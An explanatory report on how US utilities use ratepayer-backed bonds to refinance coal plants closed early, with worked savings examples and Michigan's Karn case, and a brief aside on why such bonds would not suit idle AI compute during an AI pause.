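# Ratepayer-backed bonds for closing coal plants early, and whether they could pay for idle AI compute

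## How customers pay for a coal plant, and what early closure changes

An electric utility's customers repay a ratepayer-backed bond through a dedicated charge on their bills. Issuing such a bond is usually called securitization. Several US states let a utility raise money this way when it closes a coal plant before customers have finished paying for it. The utility gets the rest of its investment back at once, and customers repay the bondholders over the following years, at a lower rate than they were paying the utility.

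Coal's decline led states to consider ratepayer-backed bonds for closing plants early. According to EconoFact, coal plants generated about half of US electricity in the early 2000s and 17 percent in 2025. It attributes the drop to cheap shale gas, other market pressures and environmental rules.

Who pays for an unwanted coal plant depends on who owns it. In some states, plant owners compete to sell power and bear the loss when a plant becomes unprofitable. In others, a single utility has a monopoly on serving its territory, owns most of the plants there and charges prices that a state commission sets. Its customers have in effect already taken on the cost of its plants, and the coal bonds refinance that obligation. An AI pause, meaning a halt to some or all training of the most capable AI models, would leave chips and data centers idle, but their owners have no captive customers who already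 owe them the purchase price, so similar bonds would have no customer obligation to refinance.

### From construction cost to monthly bill

In a rate case, the state commission decides how much revenue a utility may collect in a year. *Electricity Regulation in the US*, a 2016 guide by Lazar, gives the basic formula:

revenue requirement = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses

Operating expenses include fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation. Customers cover these dollar for dollar, so the utility profits only from the first term.

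The rate base is the investment on which a regulated utility may earn a return. The commission calculates it by taking the original cost of assets such as power plants, wires and trucks, subtracting the depreciation that customers have already paid, and making some smaller adjustments. To be included, an investment normally has to be both prudent and "used and useful." Prudent means that the decision was reasonable given the facts managers had at the time. Used and useful means that the plant is providing service, and that without it costs would be higher or service would be worse.

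Investors get their money back through depreciation. Each year customers repay part of the plant's cost, and the rate base shrinks by that amount. What they have not yet repaid is the undepreciated balance. Customers also pay a return on that balance at a rate called the cost of capital, which blends the interest owed to lenders with the profit allowed to shareholders. Lazar's illustrative utility gets 45 percent of its money from ordinary shareholders at 10 percent, 5 percent from preferred shareholders at 8 percent, and the other half from lenders at 5 to 7 percent, for a blended rate of 8.3 percent. Customers pay more than that, about 9.6 percent at a federal tax rate of 21 percent, because the utility owes income tax on the shareholders' part and collects the tax through rates. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state regulators,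 describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)".

Suppose a plant cost $1 billion and customers repay that in equal yearly amounts over 40 years. In the first year they pay $25 million in depreciation and $96 million in return. After 30 years the balance is $250 million and the yearly return is $24 million. If the plant runs its full 40 years and nobody spends more on it, the balance reaches zero and closing it raises no financial question.

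### Why old plants still carry a balance

Utilities keep investing in a coal plant after it opens. Lehr and O'Boyle (2018), in *Depreciation and Early Plant Retirements*, put the typical life of the original equipment at 30 to 40 years, but each later investment has its own depreciation schedule. If the utility in the example installs $400 million of pollution controls in year 30, the balance rises from $250 million to $650 million and the yearly return from $24 million to $62 million.

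Across the country, regulated utilities fitted major pollution controls to 77 gigawatts of coal plants between 2010 and 2019, according to Celebi, Graves and colleagues in *Managing Coal Plant Retirements for an Orderly Transition to Decarbonization*. About half of that capacity got selective catalytic reduction, which strips nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, at an average cost of $492 per kilowatt, or nearly $19 billion in total. Tomich (2021) reports in *Can a 1990s strategy help states quit coal?* that the Boswell plant in Minnesota still had $780 million to pay off, from pollution controls its owner had installed as recently as 2015.

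Celebi and his co-authors at the consultancy Brattle put utilities' unrecovered investment in coal plants nationwide at "over $100 billion." Their presentation is undated, but its latest data are from June 2021. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns against coal, cited a much higher estimate of $249 billion in 2018 from the think tank Carbon Tracker. That estimate covered the whole 277-gigawatt fleet, including plants that sell into competitive markets and have no ratepayers behind them, so the Brattle figure is the better guide to what utility customers might owe. The Brattle figure is more than five years old, though, and plants have closed and depreciated since. In the decade before it, utilities had won approval to recover only a little more than $5 billion of undepreciated coal costs by all methods, including bonds.

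### Why a plant can cost too much to run and stay open

Mike O'Boyle and Silvio Marcacci of the think tank Energy Innovation wrote in Greentech Media that by 2018, about two-thirds of the US coal fleet cost more to run than new wind and solar would have cost to build nearby. Wind and solar can't replace a coal plant on a still night, so a careful planner would probably have closed a smaller share, though still a lot of plants.

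An economist would say that the undepreciated balance should not affect the decision to close a coal plant, because the money is already spent and somebody bears the loss whether the plant runs or not. On this view, a plant should close if its fuel and upkeep cost more than new power.

A utility's shareholders gain little from cheaper fuel, because customers pay for fuel, but they can lose income when the plant leaves the rate base. In the example above, a $650 million balance earns ordinary shareholders about $29 million a year, and that income stops if the utility gets its money back and has nothing to reinvest it in. Worse, the commission could decide that a closed plant is no longer "used and useful" and refuse to let the utility collect the rest of the balance. The utility can avoid both losses by keeping the plant running and not proposing early closure.

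The used-and-useful test can give a utility a reason to run a plant more. Michael Goggin of the consultancy Grid Strategies argues in Floodlight's *Coal was on its way out* that utilities may burn coal at a loss to make a plant look more useful than it is. His firm found that 14 percent of coal plant starts by regulated utilities in the Midwest in 2023 were unprofitable, compared with 2 percent for merchant owners, whose revenue depends on market prices. RMI, which advocates for clean energy, reports a similar national pattern in *Why Regulated Utilities Lose More on Uneconomic Power Plants*. Regulated utilities own about 78 percent of coal capacity but account for 96 percent of the $23 billion lost since 2015 by running coal plants whose market revenue did not cover their operating costs. Neither comparison proves the motive Goggin suspects, because a utility that doesn't care about fuel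 costs would produce the same numbers.

The best evidence on closing plants, rather than running them, comes from *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant, 2024). Between 2006 and 2018, owners retired 26.0 percent of coal capacity in states with competitive generation and 17.2 percent in regulated states. States differ in many other ways, so the three economists built a model of a regulated utility that decides every three years how much coal capacity to retire and how much gas capacity to build. In the model, the regulator allows a lower return when customers' rates rise, and counts coal capacity in the rate base according to how much the utility uses it. They fitted the model to data on utilities in the eastern US, then simulated how the 2006 fleets would change under the low gas prices of 2018 to 2020. After 30 years, the simulated regulated utilities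 had retired 53 percent of their coal capacity. A company that only minimized costs would have retired about nine-tenths, or 71 percent more than the regulated utilities. This is a working paper and the size of the gap depends on the model, but the raw closure figures show a gap in the same direction.

Regulation is only part of the explanation, and lately it may not be the main part. Electricity demand is growing again, and S&P Global's *Federal coal plant subsidies spark debate over ratepayer costs, grid strategy* (2026) describes more than $1 billion in potential federal subsidies to extend the lives of plants that utilities had planned to retire. If the expected demand doesn't arrive, that spending could add to what customers owe on those plants.

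### Who pays when a plant closes early

Once a utility is likely to abandon a plant, accounting rules require it to remove the plant's cost from "plant in service", according to PwC's guide for utilities. The utility records the amount it expects to recover from customers after closure as a regulatory asset, which is a cost that a regulator lets it keep on its books and collect from customers later. Regulators created regulatory assets to spare customers sudden rate increases while keeping utilities solvent, according to Wirick and Gibbons (1994). The commission that regulates the utility decides who pays the balance.

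The Sierra Club's worked example is useful for comparing the options, though its numbers are hypothetical and favor closure. In the example, customers have $430 million left to pay on a coal plant. They pay $55 per megawatt-hour: $34 for fuel and operation, $9 for depreciation and $12 for the return. Wind power is available for $20 per megawatt-hour. The Sierra Club calculates the cost for faster depreciation and for bonds. The costs in the other closure rows below are sums of the same components.

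| What happens to the plant | Customers' initial cost per MWh | Who bears the remaining $430 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | $55 | Customers, with a full return to investors |
| Closes, with faster depreciation | $68 | Today's customers, over a few years |
| Closes, regulatory asset with full return | $41 | Present and future customers |
| Closes, regulatory asset with no return | $29 | Customers repay the balance; investors forgo the return |
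| Closes, full disallowance | $20 | Shareholders |
| Closes, ratepayer-backed bonds | $30 | Customers, at the bonds' interest rate |

Of the $25 drop from $55 to $30, $14 comes from replacing expensive coal power with cheaper wind, and customers would save that under an ordinary regulatory asset too. The bonds account for the other $11. A lower bill after closure does not show that closing the plant was a good idea, because with bonds, customers' bills would fall even if the replacement power cost $40, more than the $34 cost of running the coal plant.

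Faster depreciation is the simplest option. The commission speeds up the remaining payments so that the balance reaches zero around the closing date. The people who used the plant pay for it, and the utility gets its cash sooner, with less risk that a later commission changes its mind. But rates jump, because depreciation rises from $9 to $36 in the example. Some shareholders also dislike it, since they earn less in total when the balance is paid off sooner.

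With a regulatory asset, the payments can stay on the old schedule, so some fall on customers who never used the plant's power. This conflicts with the principle that users should pay, but Lehr and O'Boyle point out that those later customers also get cheaper electricity because the plant closed. The return is harder to settle. Shareholders earn more than lenders because they carry the risks of owning and operating a plant. Once the plant closes, there is no operating risk, and the only remaining risk is that regulators break their promise. That is a decent case for a lower return, but a lower return costs investors money. Under the accounting rules in PwC's guide, if customers repaid the $430 million in 20 equal yearly payments with no return, a utility that borrows at 5 percent would value those payments at about $268 million and book a pre-tax loss of about $162 million.

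Disallowance puts the cost on shareholders. Lehr and O'Boyle say commissions mostly reserve it for bad management. The argument over it predates the coal problem, and a Missouri working group set out both sides in the late 1990s in *Mitigation of Potential Stranded Costs*. Utilities argued that it was unfair to hand them the losses, because they had a duty to serve everyone in their territory, built plants that regulators judged prudent, and could not keep windfall profits. Critics answered that managers chose the plants and that shareholders had been well paid for decades. Much of the dispute is over whether the return on equity already included a premium for the risk of early closure, as consumer advocates say and utilities deny. Lazar concedes that there is no precise way to measure what return shareholders require, so a commission is unlikely to settle the matter with data.

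Bonds avoid part of this fight. Investors recover their money in full, and customers stop paying a shareholder's return on a closed plant. The utility still loses the future earnings, so it usually wants to invest the cash in a new asset that goes into the rate base, such as a wind farm. The industry calls this "capital recycling". Consumer groups can accept repayment, but David Woodsmall, a lobbyist for large Midwestern power users, told Tomich that letting utilities earn any return on the refinanced amount would be a "deal breaker".

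### Bonds from an earlier upheaval

States first designed these bonds to help utilities through the move to competitive electricity markets, not to close coal plants. When states began opening their markets in the 1990s, utilities had plants and contracts whose costs they could not recover at market prices. These were called stranded costs. States including California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island passed laws letting utilities recover them through bonds, which customers would repay through a charge that applied even if they switched to another supplier. O'Boyle and Marcacci count about 20 states that restructured their markets in that period.

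Critics in Missouri objected that the size of a stranded cost depended on a forecast of future power prices, and that once the state had made the charge irrevocable, customers could not get their money back if the forecast was wrong. The objection is weaker for a coal plant, where the balance is mostly a figure already on the utility's books. It still applies, because a commission can approve a balance that it should have cut.

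The bonds remained in use after restructuring. Florida used them to rebuild the grid after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, and later to reduce the cost of a nuclear reactor that Duke Energy retired early. Other utilities used them to cover wildfire costs. In 2019 Colorado, Montana and New Mexico passed laws that let utilities refinance coal plants closing early, and by January 2021, Tomich reported, 25 states had a securitization law of some kind.

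## How ratepayer-backed bonds work, and where the savings come from

A ratepayer-backed bond refinances what customers already owe but does not eliminate the debt. If customers still owe a utility $100 million for a coal plant, they will owe bondholders at least $100 million after the bond sale, but at perhaps 5 percent interest instead of the 7.4 percent a year the utility was collecting on the balance.

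Ratepayer-backed bonds are similar to refinancing a mortgage, but utility customers sign nothing, may have no way to refinance again if interest rates fall, and live in a state that has promised bondholders never to cut what customers owe. These terms are harsh on customers, but they are why investors accept a low interest rate.

### From the application to the bond sale

The utility starts the process by asking its state commission for permission to issue the bonds. Consumers Energy, which has about 1.9 million electric customers in Michigan, did this in September 2020 for two coal units it planned to close in 2023 at its D.E. Karn plant. To work out what customers would still owe at closing, its accountants took the units' book value at the end of 2019, added the investment they expected before the closure, and subtracted the depreciation customers would pay in the meantime. The utility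 then added transaction costs, such as fees for lawyers, underwriters and rating agencies, because the bonds pay for those too.

The commission applies a test set by state law. Michigan's test dates from 2000 and appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Public Service Commission (Excerpt)*. The main condition is a net present value saving, meaning that customers would pay less under the bonds than under ordinary rates, with future payments discounted to today. The utility must also use the money only to refinance or retire its debt or equity, and the commission must expect the bonds to carry the lowest charges that market conditions allow. If the application meets these conditions, the commission must approve it. The commission has 90 days to decide, and customers' payments can run for at most 15 years.

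The regulator approves the bonds by issuing a financing order, which is irrevocable, creates the charge on customers' bills, and allows the utility to sell the bonds but doesn't require it to. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2020) issued the Karn order that December. Consumers Energy had won an earlier order in 2017 but decided not to use it.

The bond sale came three years after the Karn order, in December 2023. Consumers Energy's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the federal securities regulator that includes the contracts and the prospectus for investors, sets out how the money moves:

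1. Consumers creates a special-purpose entity, a separate company that will own the right to the charge and issue the bonds. Consumers owns the entity and puts in cash equal to 0.5 percent of the bonds.
2. The entity sells $646 million of bonds to underwriters, who resell them to investors.
3. The entity uses the proceeds, about $639 million after fees and other upfront costs, to buy the right to the charge from Consumers.
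4. Consumers uses that money to pay off some of its own debt and equity.

The entity has no other business. Its bonds count as Consumers' debt for federal tax purposes and appear in Consumers' consolidated accounts. But only the entity legally owes the money, so investors cannot demand it from Consumers.

Consumers Energy told the commission that it expected to pay down mortgage debt and to send cash to its parent company, CMS Energy, to reduce equity. The plant's balance leaves the rate base at the same time, so customers no longer owe a return on it. But the rates set in the last rate case still include the plant's costs, so without a correction, customers would pay for the plant twice until the next rate case. Michigan corrects this with a bill credit. *Securitization for Generation Asset Retirement* (2020), from a North Carolina stakeholder group called the NC Energy Regulatory Process,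 includes model legislation that would require the utility to cut its other rates on the day the bond charge starts.

### Billing and the true-up

Consumers still bills customers and collects the money, now as an agent of the special-purpose entity. Customers pay the bond charge on each kilowatt-hour they use, and the prospectus put it at about 3.5 percent of a typical household's electricity bill. Consumers passes the money to a trustee, the Bank of New York Mellon, which pays investors twice a year. The trustee covers fees and running costs first, then interest, then principal, and then refills the 0.5 percent reserve if it has been drawn on.

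Sales never match the forecast exactly, so a periodic adjustment called the true-up keeps the charge high enough to cover the bond payments. Suppose the bonds need $12.95 million a year and the utility expects to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The charge starts at about 0.130 cents per kilowatt-hour. If sales come in 5 percent low, collections fall short by about $650,000. If sales stay at that level the next year, the utility has to collect the shortfall plus the usual $12.95 million from fewer kilowatt-hours, so the charge rises by roughly a tenth, to about 0.143 cents. Once customers have covered the shortfall, the charge drops to 0.136 cents. If the utility collects too much, the true-up lowers the charge.

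In Michigan the true-up happens at least once a year, and more often if the utility thinks the money will run short. The commission can check the arithmetic but can't reconsider whether customers should pay.

### What earns the bonds a triple-A rating

Issuers of these bonds usually seek a triple-A credit rating, the highest. In *More 2021 Polar Vortex Fallout* (2021), the law firm Mayer Brown summarized the rating agencies' main requirements: a finding, after a public hearing, that the bonds are the best option; a regulator with power over rates; an irrevocable charge that counts as property; a state promise not to interfere; and regular adjustments to the charge. The firm was reviewing bills that Texas and Oklahoma legislators had drafted in a hurry after a disastrous winter storm. Almost all of the bills lacked at least one requirement, so the firm thought the resulting bonds might miss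 the top rating.

An investor who lends against a charge on electricity bills could lose money if the utility goes bankrupt, if a later commission or legislature changes its mind about the charge, or if customers leave or use less power. The law has to deal with each of these risks separately.

If a utility went bankrupt while it still owned the right to the charge, its other creditors could claim that right. The law therefore treats the transfer to the special-purpose entity as a "true sale," in which the utility gives up its whole interest for fair value, according to *In the News* by Saber Partners, a financial adviser that has worked for state commissions on many of these bonds. Testimony from PG&E, a California utility, describes separating the bonds' credit from the company's as typically "the single most important structural driver" of such a deal, whatever the company's own finances.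 In 2023, for instance, Moody's rated the Long Island Power Authority A2, five steps below the top, but gave a provisional top rating to bonds that the authority's customers would repay. The separation is strong but not certain to hold. The Karn prospectus warns that a bankruptcy court might treat the sale as a loan to Consumers, or might merge the entity's assets with the utility's.

A true sale requires property to sell, and the right to charge people for electricity they have not yet used is an unusual kind of property. Michigan's law therefore declares it a present property right, even though collecting the money depends on future events.

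A commission can normally revisit rates in every rate case, but the irrevocable financing order removes its power to revisit the bond charge. In Michigan, only the utility can ask the commission for a rehearing. Other parties have 30 days to appeal, and the court can consider only whether the order was lawful. Even if a court later throws the order out, bonds already issued under it remain binding.

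The financing order binds the commission, but a legislature could still repeal the law behind it. To guard against this, the state makes a non-impairment pledge, promising bondholders that it won't reduce or cancel the charge. A legislature that broke the pledge would face claims that it had impaired a contract and taken private property without compensation. In its *Pre-sale* (2023) report on the Long Island bonds, Moody's called the risk remote because of these potential claims and because New York voters can't overturn the law by ballot initiative. Michigan voters can. The Karn prospectus argues that the constitutional protections should hold against voters as well as legislators, but Consumers doesn't promise to compensate investors if the law changes.

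The pledge is not a state guarantee. Michigan taxpayers don't owe bondholders anything if customers fail to pay.

**Customers who leave.** The charge is non-bypassable, meaning customers owe it whoever supplies their electricity, unless the order exempts them. Exemptions in the Karn case include existing customers of competing suppliers and certain customers who use their own power. Without this rule, customers with good alternatives would leave and the rest would cover their share, which would push more people to leave. Some customers can still avoid part of the charge. A Long Island household with solar panels pays it only on net consumption, and someone who disconnects from the grid pays no exit fee. Moody's considered this a minor problem.

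**Lower sales and unpaid bills.** The true-up is investors' main protection against these. On Long Island it has no upper limit, so the charge can keep rising until investors are repaid. The cash reserve is much smaller. For a $100 million bond with annual payments of $12.95 million, a 0.5 percent reserve would cover about two weeks of payments. Investors also allow time for the true-up to make up a shortfall. The last scheduled payment on the Karn bonds is in September 2030, but a late principal payment doesn't become a default until the final legal deadline a year later.

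A true-up only helps if enough customers remain to pay the higher charge. Moody's said it based its ratings mainly on the strength of the customer base and on judgments about law, politics and regulation. Long Island had about 1.2 million customers, mostly households, and none accounted for as much as 2 percent of revenue. Moody's was less comfortable with the size of the charge. Combined with the charges for earlier bonds, it would make up about 9.7 percent of a typical household's bill, compared with an average of around 5 percent for previous bonds of this type that Moody's rated. A charge that large might provoke a lawsuit or political pressure to repeal the law.

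### A $100 million example

Suppose customers owe $100 million on a coal plant and have ten years left to pay. The utility's cost of capital is 7.4 percent before tax, the rate Consumers Energy used in the Karn case, and customers pay at the end of each year.

Under ordinary rates, customers repay $10 million of the balance each year, plus 7.4 percent of what they owed at the start of the year. Their payments fall from $17.4 million in the first year to $16.66 million in the second and $10.74 million in the tenth, for a total of about $140.7 million.

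The bond has level payments, like most mortgages. If customers borrow an amount at interest rate *b* for *n* years, the yearly payment is:

payment = amount × b ÷ (1 − (1 + b)^−n)

At 5 percent for ten years, that is about $12.95 million a year, or $129.5 million in all. That rate is realistic. The two groups of Karn bonds paid 5.55 and 5.21 percent. CenterPoint Energy's *SIGECO Securitization I, LLC 2023 Securitization Bonds* page lists rates of 5.03 and 5.17 percent on bonds from an Indiana utility, with the last payment scheduled for 2041.

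A commission compares the two payment schedules by discounting future payments, because a dollar due in ten years is less of a burden than a dollar due now. At a discount rate of 7.4 percent, it divides a payment due in one year by 1.074, a payment due in two years by 1.074 squared, and so on. The ordinary payments are worth exactly $100 million today. The bond payments are worth $89.3 million, so the net present value saving is about $10.7 million.

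The first-year saving overstates the bond's overall benefit. Customers pay about a quarter less that year, but the bond payment then stays the same, while the payments they would have made without the bond keep falling. By the eighth year, customers pay more with the bond than without it.

The savings depend heavily on interest rates at the time the bonds are sold. When Consumers applied in 2020, it forecast that its bonds would pay an average of 1.776 percent. At that rate, the ten-year bond in the example would cost $11.0 million a year and save about $24.1 million, more than twice the saving at 5 percent.

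The table gives the results for four ways of paying, including a 20-year bond, and for three discount rates. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Ordinary rates, 10 years | 1.776% bond, 10 years | 5% bond, 10 years | 5% bond, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year payment | 17.4 | 11.0 | 12.95 | 8.0 |
| Total payments | 140.7 | 110.0 | 129.5 | 160.5 |
| Saving, discounted at 7.4% | – | 24.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
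| Saving, discounted at 5% | – | 26.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Saving, discounted at 3% | – | 27.7 | 11.1 | 2.2 |

The example leaves out transaction costs. For Karn, the commission allowed upfront costs of $10.6 million on a balance of $677.7 million, or about 1.6 percent. Adding the same share to the example would reduce the saving on the ten-year, 5 percent bond by about $1.4 million. The entity's yearly running costs would reduce it slightly further.

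### Why a longer bond looks better

Extending the 5 percent bond from ten years to 20 lowers the yearly payment to about $8.0 million and raises the saving, at a 7.4 percent discount rate, from $10.7 million to $17.6 million. But customers pay $160.5 million in total, $31 million more than with the ten-year bond and about $20 million more than if the utility had never issued a bond.

The discount rate explains this. Discounting at 7.4 percent amounts to assuming that customers can earn 7.4 percent a year on any dollar they don't have to pay yet. If they can earn 7.4 percent and owe only 5 percent, they gain 2.4 cents for each dollar that they go on owing for another year. The whole saving in the example comes from adding up those gains:

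saving = (7.4% − 5%) × the balance owed each year, discounted at 7.4% and added up

A 20-year bond keeps more of the debt outstanding for longer, so the 2.4-cent gains add up over more years. The total gain grows even if the bond's interest rate is no better and customers pay no less.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the ten-year and 20-year bonds save customers the same amount. Customers gain nothing by postponing a payment on a 5 percent loan, so the payments on either bond are worth $100 million today. Ordinary payments are worth about $110.9 million at that discount rate, so either bond saves about $10.9 million. At 3 percent, the ten-year bond saves $11.1 million and the 20-year bond only $2.2 million, because customers are paying 5 percent to postpone a debt when their money is worth only 3 percent to them.

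The right discount rate isn't obvious. The utility's cost of capital is easy to find because the commission has already set it, but it measures what the utility's investors receive, plus the tax on their profit. Customers have no particular reason to value their money at the same rate. They also differ from one another, though one charge has to serve them all. A family with credit card debt at 20 percent would be better off with the 20-year bond, because it could use the lower bills to pay off the card. A retiree with savings earning 3 percent would be better off with the ten-year bond.

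A long bond also changes who pays. In the example, customers paying ordinary rates would have cleared the debt after ten years. With the 20-year bond, half of the payments, about $80 million, come from customers in the following decade, some of whom never used the plant's electricity. Michigan's 15-year cap limits this shift, but parties can still disagree about the length of a bond. In the Karn case, they argued over whether the bonds should last eight years or 14.

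The lower bills that long bonds offer now may still be worth having, especially when a utility is also charging customers for new power plants. But a commission comparing bonds of different lengths should look at the total payments and try more than one discount rate. If the long bond is cheaper only when payments are discounted at the utility's cost of capital, its advantage comes from postponing payments, which is worth much less to some customers than to others.

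### Where the saving comes from

A triple-A borrower pays less interest than a utility, but this accounts for only a very small part of what the bonds save. In *Investor-Owned Utility Securitization* (2020), Joseph Fichera, Saber's chief executive, broke down the saving for a utility that gets half its money from lenders and half from shareholders. He compared ordinary rates for an asset with a 25-year life against bonds that stay outstanding for an average of 15 years.

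| Source of the saving | Share |
|---|---|
| No return to shareholders | 55% |
| No income tax on that return | 33% |
| Level payments | 9% |
| Lower interest | 2% |
| Lower fees based on revenue | 1% |

Lower interest rates usually account for little of the savings. For example, a utility might borrow half of its money at 5 percent and get the rest from shareholders who earn 10 percent. Each year, customers pay 2.5 percent of the balance to lenders, 5 percent to shareholders, and about 1.3 percent for federal income tax on the shareholders' profit, or roughly 8.8 percent in total. Replacing all of that financing with a bond at 5 percent saves customers 3.8 points. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from replacing shareholders with lenders and the other third from the tax. None comes from cheaper borrowing, since the utility could already borrow at 5 percent.

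The main benefit of the legal protections is that they let the utility borrow the whole amount. A utility couldn't normally finance a plant entirely with debt at a good interest rate, because lenders want shareholders to take the first losses. Ratepayer-backed bonds have almost no shareholder money behind them, only the 0.5 percent reserve, so customers take the first losses through the true-up. If a factory closes or thousands of households stop paying, everyone else's charge goes up. According to the North Carolina packet, most rating agencies also leave the bonds out, at least up to a limit, when they judge how indebted the utility is. The utility can therefore borrow the full balance without damaging its own credit rating.

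Customers pay less partly because they have taken on risk that investors used to charge them for. How much risk they add depends on what the commission would otherwise have done. If it would have made customers repay the full balance with a full return, they already carried most of the risk, and the bonds are a good deal. If a future commission might have cut the return or disallowed part of the balance, customers lose that possibility when the order becomes irrevocable. The comparison with ordinary rates omits this loss because it assumes that customers would have paid in full.

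Customers save by no longer paying tax on the utility's profit from the plant, but governments lose that revenue unless the shareholders put their money into something else that earns a taxable profit. The shareholders' loss is also hard to estimate, because they give up the future return on the plant but can invest their money elsewhere. They lose little if the commission had allowed them only what they could earn on an equally safe investment. If it had allowed more, they lose the difference, which would explain why utilities want to reinvest the cash in their own territory.

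RMI modeled the early closure of Duke Energy's Mayo coal plant in North Carolina and compared two ways of handling the balance, a regulatory asset and bonds. In both cases the utility invested in replacement power. The utility could earn at most $800 million to $1.1 billion with the regulatory asset and $600 million to $800 million with the bonds. Compared with the regulatory asset, the bonds saved customers $13 to $19 per megawatt-hour in the first year, but only $3 to $5 when RMI averaged the costs over time. RMI warned that its results were illustrative and should not be read as estimates of actual savings. Still, the first-year saving was several times the long-run one, so quoting only the first-year figure would make the bonds look much better than they are.

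In a later presentation, Fichera (2024) also lists a longer repayment period as a typical source of savings. It deserves less credit than the others because, at the same interest rate, it raises the total customers pay, while removing the shareholders' return lowers it. Level payments also raise the total, but by less. If customers repaid the 5 percent bond in the example on the old declining schedule, they would pay $127.5 million, which is $2 million less than with level payments. But at a 7.4 percent discount rate, they would save $10.1 million instead of $10.7 million.

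### Beating the utility's cost of capital is an easy test

Most of the saving comes from not paying shareholders or the tax on their profit, so even a badly priced bond will save money. Saber Partners' *Utility Recovery Bond (URB) Market Update* (2025) calls this the "Savings Trap." It recommends comparing the bond's interest rate with what other triple-A corporate borrowers pay, and no longer treating a rate below the utility's cost of capital as evidence of a good price.

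A bond can pass the usual present-value test at a rate far above the one the utility expects to pay. For Karn, Consumers expected to pay 1.776 percent, but its witness calculated that any rate below 6.829 percent would pass. In the $100 million example, suppose the underwriters sell the ten-year bond at 5.5 percent when investors would have accepted 5 percent. Customers pay an extra $3.2 million over the life of the bond, but the commission still sees a saving of $8.5 million and may well be satisfied.

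According to Fichera, no one involved in the sale has a strong reason to push for the last fraction of a percent off the interest rate. When a utility sells an ordinary bond, it benefits from a low rate at least until the next rate case, and the commission can later refuse to let it pass excessive costs on to customers. With ratepayer-backed bonds, customers pay all of the interest, and the utility mainly wants its cash. The underwriters want a quick sale. The commission has given up its right to review the charge afterward, so any mistake in the price is permanent.

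Fichera recommends that commissions hire an independent adviser with a duty to protect customers. His firm, Saber, sells that service, so its estimates of how much customers overpay call for caution, and how the market should classify and price these bonds is a separate dispute. The point about incentives doesn't depend on those estimates. Michigan's law already requires the commission to look for the lowest charges that market conditions allow, which is stricter than requiring them to beat ordinary rates, yet the North Carolina packet rates the Michigan commission's role as weak. The effect of such a requirement also depends on how well the charges are checked, and Saber quotes a contract that let a commission's adviser rely on other parties' information without verifying it.

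A long repayment period makes a high interest rate especially easy to hide. Suppose the bond in the $100 million example ran for 20 years at 6 percent instead of ten years at 5 percent. At a 7.4 percent discount rate, customers would save almost the same amount, $10.4 million, but they would pay $174 million in total instead of $129.5 million.

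## Michigan: bonds for the Karn coal units and for a power contract

Michigan's bond law, Act 142, lets a utility refinance "qualified costs" without requiring it to close anything. Legislators passed the law in 2000, when the state was opening its electricity market to competition. Qualified costs include any regulatory asset the commission recognizes and any cost the utility would be unlikely to recover in a competitive market. An abandoned coal plant fits both descriptions. The law also gives a payment to get out of a power contract as an example of a cost that can qualify.

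By 2020 Consumers Energy had applied under the law five times, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Order* (2020) in the Karn case. The commission approved bonds in four of the cases, and the company sold them in three: in 2001, in 2014 for a group of old coal units, and in 2023 for Karn 1 and 2. The other approval was for a contract with the Palisades nuclear plant, and Consumers never sold those bonds.

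### The decision to close Karn

Consumers had planned to run Karn 1 and 2 until 2031. In June 2019 the commission approved a settlement of the company's long-term plan, in which Consumers agreed to retire the units in 2023 and to apply for bonds by May 31 of that year. The state Attorney General also signed the settlement, but later fought the company over the details of the bonds.

The units were not clearly losing money. A company witness calculated that from 2015 through 2019 their energy was worth $46.4 million more than it cost to produce, or about $9 million a year. Their availability at peak demand was worth about another $21 million per unit at the 2020–21 auction price. These figures alone don't show whether closing the units was right, which also depends on the cost of their upkeep through 2031 and the price of replacement power.

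Consumers' commitment to retire the units didn't depend on the bond case, as Michael Gorman, a consultant for the manufacturer Hemlock Semiconductor, pointed out. Heidi Myers, a Consumers executive, testified that if the commission refused the bonds, the company would ask to recover the balance some other way. The settlement paired the closure with a bond application, so the company clearly cared about recovery, but nothing in the bond case shows whether it would have signed the settlement without expecting its money back.

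Karn 1 and 2 closed in June 2023, but federal orders have kept the company's J.H. Campbell plant open past its planned closing date.

### What the commission cut

Consumers applied on September 18, 2020, and the commission issued its order on December 17, the last day the law allowed. Outside parties had about six weeks to file their first testimony, and nobody cross-examined a witness at the hearing. The commission authorized $688.3 million of the $702.8 million Consumers requested.

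| | Consumers asked for | Attorney General wanted | Commission allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the two units | $691.2 million | $677.7 million | $677.7 million |
| Upfront costs | $11.6 million | $9.0 million | $10.6 million |
| Yearly running costs | $750,000 | $550,000 at most | $700,000 |
| Length of the bonds | 8 years | 14 years | 8 years |

The cut to the balance was $13.5 million that Consumers planned to spend between 2020 and the units' closure on 27 projects, which included conveyor belts, pumps and coal mills. Sebastian Coppola, the Attorney General's consultant, argued that this was maintenance, because new parts for a plant with a closing date only keep it running until then. He said the company should charge them as a yearly expense and not add them to the balance. If the commission disagreed, he wanted it to remove at least $6.5 million for work that he considered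 unnecessary or poorly justified. Consumers replied that accounting rules let it treat the parts as investments, that the commission had already reviewed many of the projects, and that the bonds would not include money the company didn't spend.

The commission excluded the whole $13.5 million to avoid confusion over which spending belonged in the bonds, not because it agreed with Coppola. It acknowledged that some of the money might go into the rate base through a separate rate case it was deciding that day. Customers could therefore still pay for part of it, plus a full return to shareholders.

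Coppola compared the company's fee estimates with what it had spent on its 2014 bonds and asked for a $2.6 million cut, of which he got $1 million. He also objected to a fee of about $351,000 a year that Consumers would collect for billing customers and passing on the money, because the company had never tracked how many hours the work took. Todd Wehner, Consumers' director of corporate finance, answered that the company would subtract the fee from the operating costs in its ordinary rates. If it does, an inflated fee would mostly move money from one part of the bill to another. The commission allowed the fee.

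Coppola's more serious complaint concerned Citigroup, which was advising Consumers on the sale and could also serve as an underwriter without competing for the job. An adviser should push for a low interest rate, which an underwriter has less reason to do. Wehner said that few firms understood these bonds and that Citigroup would rebate part of its advisory fee if it did both jobs. The commission sided with the company, observing that the municipal bond market generally prohibits the dual role but that the practice is not uncommon for corporate bonds. When Consumers Energy sold the bonds in 2023, Citigroup represented the underwriters.

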